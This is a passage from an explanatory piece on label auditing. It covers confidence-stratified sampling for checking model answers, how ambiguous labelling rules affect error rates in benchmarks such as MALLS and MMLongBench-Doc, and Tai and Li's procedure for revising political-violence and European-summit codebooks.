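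Developers can also save some human work without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then had a simulated checker sample each group in proportion to its size. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample of the same size. This saves about a fifth of the checks with almost no extra work. It works even if the model is overconfident, because the groups only need to differ in accuracy. Sampling the same number of answers from every group raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because most of the checks went to small groups.

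### Deciding what the label should mean

These calculations depend on each label being either right or wrong, but sometimes nobody has decided which rule makes a label right. The designer who uses her laptop for work 60 per cent of the time might have counted hours, days or tasks, and each could give a different deduction. If 300 of the 10,000 labels depend on a choice like this, the error rate may be 8 per cent under one rule and 11 per cent under another, and checking more labels can't settle which rule to use.

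This came up repeatedly in the public audits. More than half of the MALLS sentences that Brunello and colleagues checked had several defensible translations. For example, "Some pets are not mammals" could mean at least one pet or at least two. In MMLongBench-Doc, some answer keys gave "0" when a document didn't contain what the question asked about, while others gave "Not answerable". For one page of a brochure, the key gave "0" for the number of cats but "Not answerable" for a question about people in sunglasses.

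A program could check whether something was in a document, but a person had to decide whether its absence should count as an answer, so Zhang wrote a rule for these cases. "None" is acceptable if the page or picture exists and the thing is definitely absent from it, but not if the page itself doesn't exist. Zhang applied the rule to all 208 questions with the key "Not answerable" and changed 14. One more key seemed to need changing, and that judgment survived two rounds of review until a program searched the document and found an example of the supposedly absent thing.

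Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose a procedure for separating errors caused by unclear rules from other errors. They studied two *codebooks*, the written rules that labellers follow. One sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. The other sorts politicians' statements after European summits by who gets the credit or blame.

For each codebook, a model labelled texts that already had human labels. A program identified the category with the weakest results and the categories the model confused it with. Researchers then read five to ten of the disputed texts for each kind of confusion and decided why the two labels differed.

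| Cause of the disagreement | What to do |
|---|---|
| The rule is clear and the model broke it | Improve the model or its instructions |
| The rule is clear and the human label breaks it, or similar texts have different labels | Recheck the human labels |
| The rule is vague or contradicts itself, but its purpose is clear | Rewrite the rule |
| The rule doesn't cover the case | Have experts decide what the category should include |

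In the Pakistan codebook, the definition of assassination required the killer to have deliberately targeted the victim. But labellers following a note on the same category had to use it whenever someone found a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture, even if nobody knew the motive. Tai and Li changed the note to require evidence of targeting and clarified when to use the category "other". On 1,045 new texts, the model's F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

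They did not rewrite the rule for government attacks on civilians, although the model also did badly on those cases. People had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. Changing the rule to improve the score would have hidden this problem with the labels.

The European codebook had two conflicting instructions about statements that something "must" or "should" happen. One classified them as neutral description, while under the other, politicians could be claiming credit for future actions. After Tai and Li resolved the conflict, the average score rose from 0.65 to 0.68, although the score for the neutral category fell slightly.

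After several rounds of training, the people who first used this codebook reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Other people who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled difficult cases in discussion without writing down every decision. An auditing model that has only the text will flag labels that follow those unwritten decisions, and a reviewer who doesn't know about them may change labels that were right.

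Rewriting rules until a model's answers match the labels risks producing wording that works only for that model. The Pakistan changes, which Tai and Li developed with Meta's Llama, also helped Google's Gemma. But when they rewrote another European rule to suit Gemma, Gemma's score in that category rose by 0.04 while Llama's fell by 0.03.

A higher score also shows only that the model reproduces the existing labels more often. Tai and Li suggest having people apply the old and new rules independently, which would test whether the new wording is clearer to humans too. People could still agree on a rule that is wrong, so Tai and Li leave the final decision about what a category means to subject experts.
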